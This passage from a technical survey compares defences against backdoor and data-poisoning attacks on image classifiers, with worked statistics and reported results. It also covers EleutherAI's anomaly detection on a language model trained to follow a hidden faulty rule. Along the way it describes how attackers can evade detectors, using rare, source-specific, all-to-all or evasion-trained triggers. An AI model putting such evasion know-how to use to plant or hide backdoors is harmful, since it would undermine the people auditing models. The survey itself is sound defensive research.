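|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| (0, −2), (0, 0), (0, 2) | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −2), (1, 0), (1, 2) | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (8, −1), (8, 1) | 0 | 20 | 36 |

The average is (2, 0). The variance is 9.6 horizontally and 1.8 vertically, so v is horizontal and the score is the squared horizontal distance from 2. A defender who correctly assumes that 20 images are poisoned removes 30: all 20 stamped images and the 10 clean ones at (−1, 0).

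If the defender assumes only 10 poisoned images, they remove 15 images and leave 5 poisoned ones in the training set. If they assume 40, they remove 60, including half of the clean images. If the class contained no poisoned images, a defender who assumed 20 would still remove 30 clean ones.

The test can also fail when the assumed rate is right. Suppose the clean images vary more vertically, so that every vertical coordinate in the table is three times as large. The vertical variance is then 16.2, which makes v vertical. The 40 clean images at heights 6 and −6 score 36, and the stamped ones score only 9. Removing the 30 highest-scoring images therefore removes only clean ones, and the stamped share of the class rises from 20% to 29%.

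### SPECTRE and small numbers of poisoned images

The spectral defence can also fail in real networks. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) planted a single-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10 with 125 stamped images, and the trigger worked 63% of the time. After the spectral defence and retraining, that rate rose to 83% because the defence had removed clean images. In their experiments, the attack needed more than about 64 stamped images to work, while the spectral defence needed more than about 256.

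Their remedy is to rescale the features so that honest images vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. If μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimated average and covariance of the honest images, the whitened features are

h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).

In the stretched example, the clean images have a variance of 0.75 horizontally and 18 vertically. After whitening, the stamped images lie about 8.7 units from the average of the clean images, while every clean image lies within 1.8 units of it.

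The defender doesn't know which images are clean, so they have to estimate the covariance from the clean and stamped images together. An ordinary estimate would include the variance that the stamped images add, which would partly hide them. In the example, the stamped images would be only about 2 units from the class average, while clean images would be up to 1.6 units away. SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a small group of outliers. Its proof assumes that the features of clean images are normally distributed, and with 4,096 features it needs far more than the 5,000 images available per class. SPECTRE therefore first projects the features onto the k directions in which the class varies most.

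#### The quantum-entropy score

Even after whitening, the defender has to decide how many directions to use. A score based only on the top direction misses stamped images that stand out in several others. The total squared length counts every direction equally, including those that contain only noise.

*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) introduced a compromise, which takes its name from a measure of entropy for matrices. In SPECTRE's version, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened images in the class, stamped ones included, I is the identity matrix, and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The score is

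τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / tr(Q), with Q = exp[α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)].

After whitening, a class with no poisoned images would have a variance of about 1 in every direction. The matrix Q gives more weight to directions with extra variance, and α sets how much more. At α = 0, the score is the average squared coordinate. As α grows, the score approaches the squared coordinate in the direction with the most variance. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. At that setting, if the whitened class has variances of 9, 5 and 1 in three directions, the exponents are 4, 2 and 0, and the weights are about 87%, 12% and 2%.

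In one test with 500 stamped images, filtering by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the class, filtering by squared length left 3, and filtering with α = 4 left none. In a weaker attack with about 62 stamped images, the same three filters left 5, 22 and 5, respectively.

SPECTRE removes the highest-scoring images, again 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones. To choose k, it tries many values and keeps the one with the highest average score. It picks the target class the same way, and this choice was right for every attack with a success rate above 33%. The procedure picks a class even when the data is clean, so a defender who doesn't know whether anyone poisoned the data needs another test to find out.

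#### The comparison on CIFAR-10

The main experiments trained a network, applied one of three defences and trained again. The table gives the attack success rate after each:

| Trigger | Stamped images | No defence | Spectral | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Single pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| Single pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
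| Stripes over the whole image | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Stripes over the whole image | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |
| Stripes over the whole image | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

Robust estimation accounts for much of the improvement. With the single-pixel trigger and 250 stamped images, SPECTRE removed 249 of them. It removed 203 when whitening used the ordinary covariance, and 131 without whitening. With 125 stamped images, the three versions removed 124, 51 and 0.

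In nine runs of clean-label attacks with a 3×3 patch in each corner, SPECTRE removed every poisoned image, even when the attack used as few as 62. In one run with 125 poisoned images, the spectral defence found 1 and clustering found 17. A defence can therefore separate poisoned images from clean ones even when all the poisoned images really belong to the target class.

The spectral defence failed here with 250 stamped images, but Tran and colleagues had used it successfully with 250 on the same dataset and a similar type of network. The triggers and class pairs differed, so success at 5% poison in one set-up is weak evidence that the defence will work in another. All three defences also received the correct number of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know.

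### SCAn and triggers tied to one source class

The premise that poisoned and clean images have different features is weaker when the patch works on only one source class, as some of the TrojAI triggers do. The network then has to use the patch together with features of the source class, so the patch no longer dominates the stamped image's features. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 road-sign models with such triggers, covering all 43 target classes. Under Activation Clustering, the silhouette scores of target classes overlapped with those of clean classes. They argue that Spectral Signatures fails for the same reason but give no results for it. More generally, attackers can make the features of poisoned and clean images overlap.

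The same researchers designed SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer) to find such triggers by using information from all the classes. They write an image's features as

r = μₜ + e,

where μₜ is the identity of class t, such as a particular person's face, and e is variation such as pose or lighting. They assume that e has the same covariance S in every class. The defender estimates S from a small clean set, between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set, and so learns what ordinary variation looks like before examining a suspicious class.

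SCAn then tests whether each class fits better as one group or two. It divides the class at random into two groups and estimates their centres, μ₁ and μ₂. The direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) separates the groups best, so SCAn reassigns each image according to its position along that direction. It repeats the estimation and reassignment until the groups stop changing.

A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the features are under the two descriptions. Its statistic is

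J = 2(log L₂ − log L₁),

where L₁ is the likelihood with one group and L₂ the likelihood with two. If the centres are simple averages and the groups contain n₁ and n₂ of the n images, this becomes

J = (n₁n₂/n)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀS⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).

In the stretched example, with S equal to the covariance of the clean images, J is 16 × 75 = 1,200. J is also positive for a clean class, because two centres always fit at least as well as one. Splitting 100 normally distributed images in half along one direction gives a J of about 64, and the cut-off has to allow for this. If most classes are clean, a defender can compare J across classes and flag any class whose value is many median absolute deviations above the median.

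The assumption of equal variation is plausible for faces and road signs, which differ from picture to picture mostly in lighting and angle. It is less plausible for CIFAR-10, where frogs and lorries vary in different ways. Guo and colleagues add that SCAn fails against triggers that differ from image to image, probably because these triggers change how the poisoned images vary.

### Honest classes with several groups

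A class with no poisoned images can also contain two groups. For example, a "pets" class contains cats and dogs, and a test for two groups might separate the cats from the dogs instead of finding poisoned images.

Two early papers tested whether detection still works when a class contains several kinds of clean image. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s stamped with the trigger. Clustering still separated poisoned images from clean ones with 99.9% accuracy. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class and added stamped cars. Their spectral defence removed every stamped car in all eight runs.

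Chen and colleagues' explanation for this is that the network did not have to distinguish 7s from 8s once they shared a label, so their features stayed close together. It did have to distinguish the merged class from unstamped 4s, 5s and 6s, which the stamped ones still resembled.

These results show that the tests can find poison in a mixed class, but they also need to pass a clean mixed class. The clean version of the merged digits had a silhouette score of 0.11 and split 30/70, which made it look more suspicious than most of the other clean classes. Tao and colleagues found a larger problem when they applied Activation Clustering to images with natural triggers. Many sets of clean images had silhouette scores among the highest, above sets that contained triggered images. Nobody had poisoned those models, so the result is little evidence of how well the method finds planted triggers, but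 it shows that clean images can form well-separated clusters.

#### Density-based clustering

CCA-UD, a method from Guo and colleagues, allows a class to have any number of clusters and then tests what each one does. It finds the clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions in the feature space. The defender sets a radius and a minimum number of images. An image is a core point if at least that many images, including itself, are within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other images within the radius of one of them. The remaining images are outliers. A small dense group can therefore form its own cluster next to a much larger one.

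To decide whether a cluster contains poison, the defender needs a few clean images of each class. They subtract the average features of the clean images in the class from the average features of the cluster, then add the difference to the features of clean images from other classes. If a large share of those images are misclassified, the cluster is suspicious. The difference for a cluster of aeroplanes seen from below should have little effect on a dog's features, but the difference for a cluster of stamped images should contain the trigger's effect and move the dog into the target class.

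This check tests whether the cluster's features cause misclassification, which is closer to the definition of a trojan than cluster size is. Guo and colleagues report that CCA-UD outperformed earlier clustering methods on five datasets, including for clean-label attacks and triggers tied to one source class. The defender still has to choose the radius and the minimum number of images.

### The CIFAR-10 benchmark and later re-tests

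Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, compared the early methods on the same attack. They changed one pixel in each of 1,000 aeroplane pictures, labelled the pictures "bird" and added them to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. These images made up a sixth of the enlarged bird class. They varied the size of the change to the pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

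The paper that proposed Cluster Impurity tested it alongside Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering. The paper set the false positive rate of Spectral Signatures at 50%, because that method found few stamped images at lower rates. For Activation Clustering, the paper assumed that the defender already knew the target class and always removed the right cluster. Cluster Impurity allows several clusters per class, blurs the images slightly and flags a cluster if blurring changes the predicted label of many of its images.

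| Change to the pixel | Spectral: stamped found | Clustering: stamped found | Clustering: clean removed | Impurity: stamped found | Impurity: clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 44.3% | 62.2% | 5.7% | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 47.4% | 76.3% | 4.0% | 97.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.40 | 61.6% | 84.7% | 3.6% | 98.5% | 0.4% |

Removing half of the training images at random would remove about half of the stamped ones, so the spectral score was no better than chance for the smaller changes. This is partly because Xiang and colleagues used one cut-off score for all ten classes, whereas Tran and colleagues remove a fixed share from each. A class with naturally varied images will have more high scores.

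The false positive rates for clustering also understate the loss of clean bird images. The rates are calculated over clean images in all ten classes, but the defender removed images only from the bird class. At a rate of 3.6%, that is about 1,800 of the 5,000 clean bird images. When the stamped images came from three source classes instead of one, clustering found between 57% and 87% of them, and Cluster Impurity found at least 97.6%.

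Blurring suits this attack because it easily removes a one-pixel trigger. Guo and colleagues point out that Cluster Impurity works only if the filter removes the trigger and the poisoned images have false labels. A large yellow square would probably survive a 2×2 blur. The choice of trigger may also partly explain the weak results for the other two methods. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single pixel on CIFAR-10 as an example of a trigger too subtle to separate the features well.

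More recently, in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) planted several trojans in the same model, as might happen when people collect training images from the internet. They used seven attacks at once on CIFAR-10, six on GTSRB and five on Imagenette, including a patch attack on each dataset. The model learned all of them, and its clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

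Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures both miss some attacks. On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures, set to remove 15% of each class, was the best of the existing defences that didn't greatly reduce clean accuracy, but it failed completely against three of the seven attacks. When several attacks share a target class, Activation Clustering's two-way split or Spectral Signatures' single direction may find one poisoned group and miss the others.

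Alex and colleagues propose a method that uses each image's loss during a short training run instead of the final features. It removes the images whose loss curves differ most from those of 250 trusted clean images. With this method, the average attack success rate was 8.0% on CIFAR-10, 10.3% on GTSRB and 19.2% on Imagenette, compared with averages of 63.4%, 74.8% and 41.7% for the other defences. Alex and colleagues ran these tests themselves and tuned all the methods on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 and MNIST dominate the field, and Abad and colleagues found that results on such small datasets don't carry over to harder ones.

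*SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies the spectral score to federated learning, in which many participants train a model together. It flags images that score well above the class average instead of removing a fixed share, so it doesn't require an assumed poisoning rate. However, it still works only if the stamped images largely determine the direction in which the class varies most.

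## Checking images that arrive after deployment, singly and in batches

An attacker must give the model a triggered image to use a trojan, so a detector can check each image as it arrives. The detector often has to decide within a fraction of a second, and every false alarm blocks a legitimate image. Most detectors of this kind alter the image and measure how the prediction changes, on the assumption that a prediction based on a small patch will change differently from one based on a whole object.

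### STRIP and the entropy of blended images

STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues published in 2019, blends the incoming image with a series of clean ones. If the image has a trigger patch, the patch should show through in every blend, and the model should keep predicting the target class confidently. If the image is clean, each blend contains two objects and no trigger to override them, so the model should be less confident.

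Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is. It is 0 when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. If pₙₖ is the probability of class k for the nth of N blends, STRIP's statistic is the average entropy

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₖ pₙₖ log₂ pₙₖ.

In an invented example with three blends per image, the model gives every blend of a stamped image a 97% probability for the target class and 3% for one other class. Each blend has an entropy of 0.19 bits, so the mean, H, is also 0.19 bits. For the three blends of a clean image, the model splits the probability between classes 50/50, 60/40 and 70/20/10. Their entropies are 1.00, 0.97 and 1.16 bits, so H is 1.04 bits.

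The statistic H measures the model's uncertainty on each blend separately, so it can be low even when the predicted class changes from blend to blend. If the model gave 97% to a different class each time, H would still be 0.19, and STRIP would flag the image as triggered.

The cut-off is a low quantile of the entropy H for clean validation images, so a 1% setting rejects the 1% of those images with the lowest entropy. The test needs the model's class probabilities and some clean images, but not the model's weights.

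### Images that no entropy cut-off separates

In *MISA*, Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) compared their detector of the same name with STRIP at its suggested 1% setting. They trained 376 models with fixed triggers, mostly patches but also photo filters and patterns spread over the whole image. The table shows average detection and false alarm rates for these models. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothes.

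| Dataset | STRIP: triggered images caught | STRIP: clean images flagged | MISA: triggered images caught | MISA: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 49.8% | 1.8% | 90.8% | 0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.9% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 3.0% | 98.6% | 15.0% |
| GTSRB | 26.2% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 18.7% |

The comparison overstates MISA's advantage over STRIP on three of the four datasets, because MISA flags far more clean images there. A looser cut-off would let STRIP catch more triggers too. But Kiourti and colleagues concluded from the ROC curves for MNIST and GTSRB that STRIP has no better cut-off on those datasets. STRIP's detection rate on GTSRB also had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points between models, so it worked well on some and hardly at all on others.

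Blending can destroy the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues added a picture of a road sign stamped with the trigger to a clean picture that was white where the patch would be. White pixels are already at maximum brightness, so adding the patch changed nothing, and the model predicted the clean picture's label. In another case, the model assigned the blend to a class that matched neither the target nor the original pictures. Blends look unlike the training data, so the model may respond to them unpredictably.

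On GTSRB, some triggered images had higher entropy than clean ones when the patch was on the main part of the sign. A rule that flags low entropy would then flag the clean images first, whatever the cut-off.

STRIP also assumes that the patch always leads to the same class. In the BadNets all-to-all attack, which turned every digit into the next one up, a stamped 4 became a 5 and a stamped 7 became an 8. A blend of a stamped 4 with a clean 7 contains two digits, so the model may split its probability between 5 and 8, just as it would between 4 and 7 without the patch. An all-to-all attack therefore removes the main reason to expect low entropy.

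### Pasting the suspicious region onto other images

SentiNet, a detector from 2018, tests the most important region of an image rather than blending whole images. It uses the model's weights to make a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. It then cuts out the region that contributed most, pastes it onto clean images and counts how often the model predicts the class it gave the original image. A real dog's head will make the model label some of these images "dog", but a trigger patch should change the prediction on nearly all of them. To set the boundary beyond which a cut-out is suspicious, SentiNet measures how often cut-outs from clean images fool the model.

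A large cut-out pasted onto an image can change the prediction just by covering the object underneath. A fair detection threshold has to account for this, for example by measuring how much a meaningless pattern of the same size and shape disrupts the model's predictions.

MISA uses a similar paste test but chooses its region differently. It first computes an attribution for each pixel, which estimates how much the pixel contributed to the predicted class compared with a baseline such as a black image. A one-class support vector machine, which has learned the normal range of attribution patterns from clean images alone, then checks whether the image's pattern falls within that range. This first check is deliberately loose and flags about 70% of clean images.

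For each flagged image, MISA keeps the pixels whose attributions are more than two standard deviations above the image's average. It pastes them onto 100 clean images from other classes and raises an alarm if the classifier assigns at least half of these to the class it predicted for the flagged image. If the image passes, MISA repeats the procedure with the activations of the next layer, and so on through the network.

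The later layers help to find large patches but cause many of the false alarms:

| Trigger | Caught using pixels | Caught using later layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 5×5 patch | 85.1% | 96.9% |
| 8×8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch at the centre of the image | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Patch at the bottom | 93.0% | 99.3% |

On clean models, the pixel version flagged 2.8% of images and the version with later layers flagged 14.7%. The extra alarms probably arise because features copied from a later layer can contain much of the information that identifies an object. For example, pasting the important features of a real shirt into those of other clothes may cause the rest of the network to classify them as shirts. A defender who expects only small patches near the edge could avoid most of these alarms by using the pixel version.

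Detection also depends on the quality of the attribution map. Kiourti and colleagues replaced MISA's attributions with Grad-CAM, the coarser kind of map that SentiNet uses, and tested this version on one road-sign model with a square trigger. The detection rate fell from 100% to 70.7%, and the false positive rate rose from 1.2% to 4.3%. They left out MISA's first check in that test, so the false positive rates aren't directly comparable. The test also covers only part of SentiNet's procedure.

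An all-to-all attack also defeats the usual paste test. Suppose the model classifies a stamped 4 as a 5, and the detector cuts out the patch and pastes it onto images of the nine digits other than 5. Only the 4s become 5s. If the digits are equally common, about 11% of the images move to the predicted class, well below MISA's 50% cut-off. Counting every changed label would catch the patch, but it would also count images whose label changed only because the cut-out hid the digit.

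MISA is also slow. Kiourti and colleagues report that it took about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction, or 93 to 290 milliseconds per image on their small networks.

### Comparing how an image survives different corruptions

STRIP, SentiNet and MISA all need clean images. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced TeCo, which needs only the predicted label. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, to the image at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The test statistic is the standard deviation of those 15 numbers.

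The idea is that most corruptions degrade a clean image's features at a similar rate, while a trigger may survive one corruption completely and fail immediately under another. Heavy blur might erase a tiny patch that a brightness change leaves almost intact. With five corruptions instead of 15, a clean image might have values of 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.49, while a stamped image might have 6, 6, 1, 6 and 2, with a standard deviation of 2.23.

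Liu and colleagues tested seven attacks on five datasets, with a convolutional network and a vision transformer for each. The areas under the ROC curve for ordinary BadNets patches were:

| Dataset | STRIP, convolutional | TeCo, convolutional | STRIP, transformer | TeCo, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.790 | 0.911 | 0.736 | 0.682 |
| GTSRB | 0.871 | 0.869 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.939 | 0.847 | 0.905 |
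| TinyImageNet | 0.852 | 0.987 | 0.737 | 0.979 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.921 | 0.974 | 0.992 | 0.978 |

TeCo did better in six of the ten comparisons. Its average over all seven attacks was 0.943, but much of its lead over STRIP came from triggers that aren't fixed patches. For Nguyen and Tran's attack, where every image has its own trigger, STRIP's area was between 0.25 and 0.43 in nine of the ten settings, which is worse than guessing. The attack trains the model not to respond to patterns made for other images, so blending probably spoils the pattern and makes the model's predictions less certain than they are for blends of clean images.

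A third detector, which looks for traces of the trigger in the image's frequencies, scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on patches in the smaller datasets, better than STRIP or TeCo. On the larger ImageNet pictures, it scored 0.53, almost chance. No single detector was best for patches in every setting.

TeCo's main weakness is its cut-off. Without clean images, the defender can't set the cut-off at a quantile of clean scores, so Liu and colleagues tried a fixed value of 1 for every model, which gave an average accuracy of about 79%. For the convolutional network on TinyImageNet, accuracy was only 65% because the cut-off was in the wrong place, even though TeCo's scores ranked the images well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.969.

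Liu and colleagues also tried to train trojans that evade TeCo. They added a loss term that makes a triggered image react to corruption like its clean version. For a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, this lowered TeCo's area from 0.911 to 0.675 in one setting, but the attack success rate fell from 95% to 30%. With a different trigger, a faint pattern unique to each image, TeCo's area fell from 0.868 to 0.591 while the attack still succeeded on about 92% of images. The same attack did not evade TeCo on GTSRB or CIFAR-100, where the area stayed above 0.9.

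The test needs up to 75 corrupted copies of each image. Using fewer severity levels reduces the computation, usually with a modest loss of performance.

### Masking the image bit by bit

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name for checking images sent to a pretrained vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into feature vectors for other systems, such as a classifier or a captioning model. The method needs the encoder's output for the incoming image but no clean images.

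One test divides the picture into a 16×16 grid and adds the 256 squares to a mask one at a time, in random order. If a patch determines the image's features, masking other parts of the picture should change them very little. Once the mask covers enough of the patch, the features should jump to those of the real object. A clean image's features should change more steadily.

BackdoorIDS turns this into a test in three steps:

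1. It computes the features after each masking step and keeps the first three-quarters of the sequence, because heavy masking makes even clean features jump.
2. It finds the average distance between the first five feature vectors. A trigger that fits in one square has only about a 2% chance of disappearing this early, so the distance should be tiny for a stamped image.
3. It multiplies that distance by a scaling factor and uses the result as the radius for DBSCAN, the density-based clustering method that CCA-UD also uses. More than one cluster means an alarm.

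The scaling factor acts as the threshold. Huang and colleagues used 5 for smaller networks and 50 for large pretrained ones. A higher factor joins more of the sequence into one cluster, so the test raises fewer false alarms but misses more triggers.

| Attack and encoder | Trigger | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | Patch | 95.8% | 17.4% |
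| Drupe, ResNet-34 | Patch | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | Optimised patch | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | Optimised patch | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | Pattern blended over the image | 97.0% | 23.8% |

BackdoorIDS caught more triggered images than the two rival detectors in every row, but these false positive rates would be hard to accept in everyday use. In the Drupe test, where about 5% of the images had the trigger, the detector raised 523 correct alarms and 2,138 wrong ones, so about one alarm in five was correct. Live traffic would probably contain a smaller share of triggered images, which would make the share of correct alarms smaller too.

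The filter also rejects some clean images. For the BadCLIP transformer, it cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to 4.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 61.4% to 46.9% when each rejected clean image was counted as an error. Huang and colleagues argue that the extra security justifies this loss. That may be true for a system that can send rejected images to a person, but not for one that has to act on every image.

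About half of the stamped images that the detector missed in the Drupe test did not activate the trojan. JPEG compression caused a more serious failure. At quality settings below 40, BackdoorIDS could no longer recognise triggered images for the BadCLIP transformer. Many websites compress uploaded pictures, so a defender would have to test the detector on images compressed in the same way.

### Replacing one region at a time

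*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, which tries to remove the trigger as well as detect it. TRIM needs only the predicted label from the classifier. A separate network divides the image into regions such as objects, parts of objects and areas of texture. TRIM repaints one region at a time to match its surroundings and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, it marks the region as suspicious. It then repaints all the marked regions in the original image and returns the classifier's label for the result.

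TRIM ignores regions that cover more than 25% of the image, because repainting a real object, such as an aeroplane, would change the label just as repainting a trigger does. This area limit is the method's most important cut-off. In tests, limits of 20–30% left the fewest successful attacks. A lower limit can exclude the trigger, and a higher one makes TRIM repaint real objects.

With a 3×3 BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the attack success rate from 97.2% to 3.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.2%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the success rate fell from 96.0% to 6.0% and clean accuracy from 85.1% to 78.7%. A 7×7 patch on CIFAR-10 was easier to remove, and the success rate fell to 0.6%.

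TRIM reduced the average success rate of five attacks on the ImageNet selection from 78.5% to 5.1%. This comparison understates the defence's effect because one of the attacks worked only 10.5% of the time without any defence, which is about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Without that attack, the average falls from 95.5% to 4.8%.

All-to-all attacks are less of a problem for TRIM than for STRIP, because removing the patch should restore the true label whatever the wrong label was. TRIM reduced the success rate of an all-to-all BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 from 89.2% to 3.4%. The paper compares TRIM with three other defences in this setting, but not with STRIP.

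The method can miss a trigger if two patches in the same image each force the target class. Repainting either patch leaves the other working, so the label doesn't change and neither region looks suspicious. In a test with two triggers, TRIM still cut the attack success rate from 91.6% to 3.5% and wrongly flagged 5.2% of clean images. This suggests that in most images at least one of the patches could not force the target class alone, but an attacker could train both to do so. TRIM did worse against triggers that differ from image to image, with 16.3% of attacks still succeeding.

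A clean image can fail the test when a small region determines its true class. The blue octagonal signs in TrojAI differed only in a symbol at the centre, so repainting it could turn one sign into another. The digits on a speed-limit sign could cause the same problem. Objects in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually fill more of the picture, so the reported false positive rates may not apply to road signs.

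The time needed for repainting depends on the method. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 5.9 seconds for one reconstruction with Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, and 0.02 seconds with a simple method that fills the gap from nearby pixels. TRIM also keeps a record of regions it has already checked, so after 1,000 images it repainted only 10% of candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on the ImageNet selection.

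### When pooling images helps

A score that is too weak to detect a trigger in one image may still be enough to detect an attack across many, but only if the trigger shifts scores in a consistent direction. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, found that the same patch moved the activations of different images in a similar direction in a trojaned CIFAR-10 network, but had almost no effect in a clean one.

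Suppose clean scores have a standard deviation of σ and the trigger raises a score by d standard deviations. If a share p of n images carry the trigger, the average score of the batch rises by p·d·σ. Chance makes the average of n independent clean scores vary by about σ/√n, the standard error. The attack therefore moves the batch average by

p·d·√n standard errors.

If triggered images make up p = 5% of a batch and their mean score is d = 2 standard deviations from that of clean images, the batch's mean score shifts by 1.0 standard errors for 100 images and 3.2 for 1,000. One triggered image among 100 shifts it by only 0.2.

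The defender could instead look at the highest score in the batch. The table compares the two rules when each wrongly flags 5% of clean batches, assuming normally distributed scores:

| Images in the batch | Triggered images | d | Shift of the average, in standard errors | Batches caught by the average | Batches caught by the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 7% | 14% |
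| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 13% | 96% |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 26% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2 | 3.2 | 94% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 3.2 | 94% | 22% |

Averaging works best when the attacker sends many images that each look only slightly unusual. It hides a single image, even a very unusual one. An attacker who needs to get through a door once would send one image, so testing the average would be a poor defence there.

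If a batch of n images contains m triggered ones, the same shift is m·d/√n, so adding clean images makes a fixed number of triggered ones harder to detect. Five triggered images with d = 2 move the average of 100 images by 1.0 standard errors, but the average of 1,000 by only 0.3. A larger batch helps only if it also contains more triggered images. Catching 95% of attacks takes about 1,100 images if 5% of them are triggered, and about 27,000 if 1% are.

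Sorting the images by predicted class can make a trigger much easier to detect, because a successful trigger makes the classifier assign the images to the target class. In the batch of 1,000 with 50 triggered images and d = 2, if the 950 clean images divide evenly among ten classes, the target group contains 95 clean images and 50 triggered ones. The shift in that group is 100/√145, or 8.3 standard errors instead of 3.2. The defender has to allow for testing ten groups, and the advantage shrinks if the attack has many target classes.

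Pooling also makes the test more sensitive to harmless changes. If dusk raises every clean score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the change is hard to detect in any single image, but the average of 1,000 images moves by 3.2 standard errors, as far as it would if 5% of them carried the trigger. The validation images therefore have to match the live ones much more closely than they would for a test of single images. Scores from consecutive frames of one camera also rise and fall together, so 1,000 frames contain less information than 1,000 separate pictures, and the real standard error is larger than σ/√n.

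Even a correct batch alarm doesn't identify the triggered images, and it comes only after the system has received the whole batch. A website can hold uploaded pictures until then, but a car has to respond to each road sign as it appears and can't wait for a batch of 1,000.

### EleutherAI's batch scores

EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, compared scores that judge one item at a time with scores that also use statistics from the whole test set. The experiments used language models, not image classifiers. The researchers trained the Mistral 7B model to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, and to follow a faulty rule when the prompt contained a name from another. The detectors were fitted to normal behaviour on easy questions with names from the first group. They then had to detect when the model used the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

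The best score for single prompts had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.87, compared with 0.94 for the best score that used the whole test set. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a short announcement, reports better performance from methods that evaluate entire batches, with very good results on many tasks but not all.

The winning method adapts SPECTRE's quantum-entropy score, using trusted prompts for the whitening. The batch determines which directions get the most weight, but each prompt gets its own score. The method can therefore flag individual prompts, which avoids the main weakness of the batch average.

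A later paper on the same work, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), weakens the general claim that access to the batch improves detection. On Mistral, the quantum-entropy score, which used the test set, reached 0.936, compared with 0.852 for the best single-prompt score. But the two other scores that used the test set reached only 0.828 and 0.778.

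On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was smaller, at 0.791 against 0.762. Detectors worked well on arithmetic questions but averaged close to chance on the other datasets, partly because the model had not learned the two ways of answering on some of them.

EleutherAI ran one small experiment on images, using adversarial images instead of trojans. A standard distance score detected them with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance on one trained to resist them. The researchers reported no batch score for images and did not test patch triggers.

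There is reason to expect some of the language-model result to carry over to image classifiers. EleutherAI suggests that batches help when a system has only a few abnormal modes, because the batch then contains many examples of each. A trojan with one fixed patch fits that description. SPECTRE had also already found stamped images in CIFAR-10 training data.

Rare triggers are the main obstacle. Johnston and colleagues point out that SPECTRE assumes anomalies are rare and the defender has no trusted data, whereas in their own experiments anomalies are common and the defender has trusted data. If a trigger moves the whitened features by 5 units and half the batch carries it, the variance in that direction rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 25 = 6.25, on top of a normal variance of 1. If only one image in 1,000 carries it, the variance rises by 0.025, which would be hard to distinguish from chance in a batch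 of 1,000. Grouping the images by predicted class would raise the share of triggered images in the target group, but only to about 1% with ten equal classes.

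## Reconstructing the trigger from clean validation images

Without waiting for an attacker to send a triggered image, a defender with a trained model and some clean images can use trigger reconstruction to look for a class that an unusually small patch can make the model predict. *Neural Cleanse* makes the best-known argument for this approach.

### The shortcut argument

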